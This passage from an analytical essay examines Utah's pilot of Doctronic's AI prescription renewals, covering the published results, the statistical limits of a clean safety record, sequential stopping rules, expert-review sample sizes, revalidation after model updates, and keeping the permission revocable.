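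The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

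This is a fair defence of the first stage. But that stage is meant to find out whether the doctors can stop checking every renewal, and their checks can't show that the later stages will be safe. The American College of Physicians aimed its objection more precisely at any plan to let an AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

### The first results

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its doctors and its AI disagreed, and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most.

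Results for the first five months followed in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations at first, and with 97% after a second review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

The second review raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97% by turning about two-thirds of the disagreements into agreements. According to the state's letter to the board, cases go to further review when the doctor and the AI disagree. If only those cases got a second review, the agreement rate could rise but never fall. A fairer procedure would also send a second reviewer some of the renewals that the first reviewer had approved.

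The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained figures that Doctronic had given the state, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) recounts that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged safety concerns about 13 renewals on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

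The AI therefore completed only about a quarter of requests, well below the 72% in the earlier results. The two figures probably have different denominators, because some requests would have failed the identity check or gone to a doctor before the AI made a recommendation. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, said in July that the system had been overly cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

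That caution protects patients, but it also makes the evidence accumulate slowly. At fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, the AI would need at least 33 months to complete 2,250, and the agreement allows at most 24.

### What a clean record can rule out

If none of these patients came to harm, the rule of three puts the harm rate at no more than 1.2% after 250 renewals and 0.5% after 600. A rate of 0.5% would still mean 5,000 people harmed in every million renewals.

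Even these limits are too optimistic. If the 600 renewals were spread evenly over nine classes of drug, each class would have about 67, and finding no harm among those for blood thinners would rule out only a harm rate above 4.5%. Harm may also go unreported, because Doctronic has to report only the harm it becomes aware of. If it learned of one case in five, 600 renewals without a report would rule out only a harm rate above 2.5%. As long as a doctor checks each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, the absence of harm is evidence about the AI and the doctor together.

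The 13 safety disagreements are more informative, because doctors can record an unsafe decision even if it hurts nobody. If all 13 were among the renewals that the AI completed, the doctors considered more than 2% of those unsafe. With 600 renewals, the 95% interval would run from about 1.2% to 3.7%.

Whether that is a poor result depends on how often doctors renew prescriptions unsafely, which the pilot does not measure. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic promises "clinical equivalency" with traditional care. But the agreement sets no margin and includes no comparison group of patients whose own doctors renew their prescriptions. It lists benchmarks, such as the share of requests the AI approves and how often doctors agree with it, but gives no number for any of them.

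The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether the AI should have access to patients' health records, argues that ordinary renewals often get only limited review too, but acknowledges that national data on this are limited. The pilot could have supplied some data. If two doctors independently decided a sample of requests without seeing the AI's answer, the office would learn how often doctors disagree with each other.

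That would still measure agreement rather than health, and it could overlook mistakes caused by missing information. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no evidence in the public documents that the AI can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, although some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests. If the reviewing doctors see only what the AI has collected, they may approve a renewal that the patient's own doctor would refuse.

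### Deciding in advance when to stop

The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the benchmarks have no numbers, so nobody can tell which result would lead officials to do so. They could explain away a bad month, or cancel a good system after one alarming news story. Publishing a stopping rule before the first renewal would make both harder, for the same reason that drug regulators want the margin in writing before the trial.

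Monthly reports also let the state test the results repeatedly, which raises the chance of wrongly widening the AI's permission. Suppose the state ran an ordinary test with a 2.5% error rate every month for ten months, and widened permission the first time the AI passed. An AI exactly at the limit would have almost a 10% chance of passing at least once.

A running test avoids this. The statistician Abraham Wald developed tests of this kind during the Second World War for inspecting manufactured goods. Suppose a regulator accepts a rate of 2% unsafe renewals but not 4%. It starts a score at 1 and updates it after each review:

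- For an unsafe renewal, multiply the score by 0.04/0.02, or 2.
- For a safe renewal, multiply it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

The regulator suspends the AI if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 2% or lower, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20, even if somebody checks the score every day for years. Five unsafe renewals in a row at the start would be enough to suspend the system.

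The next table shows how long the rule would take if doctors reviewed a random 5% of renewals, the lowest share that Utah's third stage allows:

| True share of unsafe renewals | Reviews before suspension, on average | Renewals issued by then | Unsafe renewals issued by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | about 90 | 1,800 | about 140 |
| 4% | about 400 | 8,000 | about 320 |
| 3% | about 4,000 | 80,000 | about 2,400 |

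The worst system does the least damage because the regulator catches it soonest, while a mediocre one can run for a long time. Reviewing 10% of renewals instead of 5% would halve the numbers in the last two columns but take twice as much of the doctors' time per month.

The regulator can use the same test in reverse to decide whether to widen permission. Each unsafe renewal now halves the score, and each safe one multiplies it by about 1.02. After 146 safe renewals in a row, the score reaches 20, which rules out an unsafe-renewal rate of 4% or more. A regulator that had committed to checking the results only once would need 74 in a row, so being able to check at any time roughly doubles the number of reviews needed.

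Severe harm should lead to suspension sooner. If a renewal probably caused even one death, a regulator could suspend AI renewals for that whole class of drugs until someone has investigated. It could also suspend a system when the monthly report is late or incomplete, so that a company never gains by reporting less.

### How many expert reviews it takes

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, propose a formal test for the step from supervised to unsupervised work. One model produces an answer and another, the verifier, scores it. If the score reaches a threshold, the system releases the answer. If not, the first model tries again, up to a set number of rounds, and then the task goes to a human expert. The organisation wants to automate as many tasks as it can while keeping the error rate among released answers below a tolerance, such as 5%. It proceeds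 as follows:

1. Run the system on trial tasks, each with a randomly chosen threshold, until experts have judged a fixed number of answers that passed the verifier.
2. For every combination of threshold and number of rounds, assume that the error rate is at or above the tolerance, and approve the combination only if the experts found too few errors for that to be plausible.
3. Make the tests stricter to allow for the number of combinations, so that the chance of approving any bad one stays small.
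4. Use the approved combination that automates the most tasks. If none passes, experts keep doing all the work.

Cho and Sun show that the number of expert reviews needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the tolerance. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many reviews. For a single combination, a tolerance of 5% and a 5% chance of wrongly approving it, a standard approximation gives these figures:

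| True error rate | Gap, in points | Reviews for a 90% chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | about 320 |
| 3% | 2 | about 830 |
| 4% | 1 | about 3,700 |
| 4.5% | 0.5 | about 15,600 |

Certifying a system that is only just good enough takes far more reviews than certifying one that is much better than it has to be. Utah's 250 reviews would suit only a system that is much better. If the state had tolerated disagreement on 5% of renewals, a system would have needed six or fewer disagreements in 250 to pass. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have passed less than 40% of the time.

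In a test on questions about financial reports, the share of tasks that the system handled alone rose from 2.5% to 24% as experts judged more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well within the 5% tolerance. Simpler rules, which released answers after consistently high verifier scores, either exceeded the tolerance or automated at most 1.3% of tasks. Even with the better method, experts still had to handle about three-quarters of the tasks.

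The tolerance in this method is a fixed ceiling. The method treats the experts' verdicts as correct, so it can't show whether the experts make fewer mistakes than the AI. It also counts a misread date the same as a severe error, unless the organisation tests for severe errors separately. The guarantee holds only while the tasks resemble the trial tasks and both models stay the same.

### When the model changes

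Doctronic's proposal includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and regularly updating its guidelines, but the agreement doesn't require the count of reviewed patients to restart after a change. If the company had changed the system once a quarter, each version would have completed about 200 renewals by September, and 200 renewals without harm rule out only a harm rate above 1.5%.

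Starting again after every small change would be wasteful and might discourage a company from fixing faults. A cheaper method is to run the old and new versions on the same stored requests and have doctors review only those on which they disagree, since only these requests can make the versions' error rates differ. If they disagree on 3% of 2,000 requests, the doctors have 60 to review. To guard against biocreep, the regulator would also have to add up the losses since the version it first approved.

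Stored requests are a limited test of a new version, because the AI interviews patients and the new version may ask a question that nobody answered in the stored conversation. After a large change, such as a new underlying model, it seems safer to return to the first stage for a while, with doctors checking renewals before they reach the pharmacy. The regulator could let the company install an urgent safety fix at once and test it afterwards, provided that the fix only makes the system refuse or escalate more cases.

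### Early users carry the risk

In any staged scheme, the first users help to find out how dangerous the system is. Utah protects its first patients well, since a doctor checks their renewals in advance. The risk rises for the next 1,000, who may have the medicine before a doctor reviews the renewal. If 2% of those renewals were unsafe, 20 people would receive a drug they shouldn't take. A doctor who caught the mistake within a few days could still prevent most of the harm from a 90-day supply, but the agreement sets no deadline for the review.

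These patients consent, and they can ask for a human doctor at any point. They may also get a quick, cheap renewal that they would otherwise have gone without. But the state scheduled most measurements of benefits for the later stages. Checking safety first is sensible, though it means that the early patients take a risk before the state has robust evidence of benefits.

It is also unclear who would pay if a patient were injured. TechTarget reports that the legal scholar Michelle Mello considers the contract murky on Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The company carries malpractice insurance. But according to researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic, its terms of service cap damages, require arbitration and deny that a doctor–patient relationship exists. If the public is to learn from early users' experience, the state could reasonably require the company to compensate injured users without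 proof of fault.

### Taking permission back

The state says it runs 12-month trials to gather data before it changes the law permanently (Utah Department of Commerce). A time limit is a useful safeguard because the permission lapses unless somebody decides to renew it. The first 12 months of Doctronic's waiver ended in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still available in November, so the state has presumably extended the waiver.

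Meanwhile, Utah has permitted other systems. Mello, who wrote *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk, but warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI soon leads to many more. By then the state had allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October the state authorised an AI system to write first prescriptions for acne, though a doctor must review every case. The new round of pilots also covers physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that this round includes outside evaluators. That addresses one weakness of the first pilot.

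Withdrawing permission is easy at this scale. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, and Utah's doctors could take those back with little extra work. But if the AI handled most of the state's renewals, suspending it would overwhelm the doctors, as in the earlier example of professionals who kept only a tenth of the cases, and some patients would run out of medicine. The regulator would then have to choose between a faulty AI and no renewals for those patients, and might keep a system it would never have approved.

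The agreement also lets Doctronic end the arrangement at any time for any reason, so patients could lose the service even if it were perfectly safe. A state that relies on such a system needs doctors in reserve either way.

One option is to cap the AI's share of the work at what people could take back at short notice. If doctors could double the number of renewals they handle for a few weeks, the AI's share should not exceed half. Some patients would wait longer for a doctor under the cap, and the company would object to being held back after passing every test. But without the cap, each stage the AI completed would make it harder for the state to cancel the pilot.
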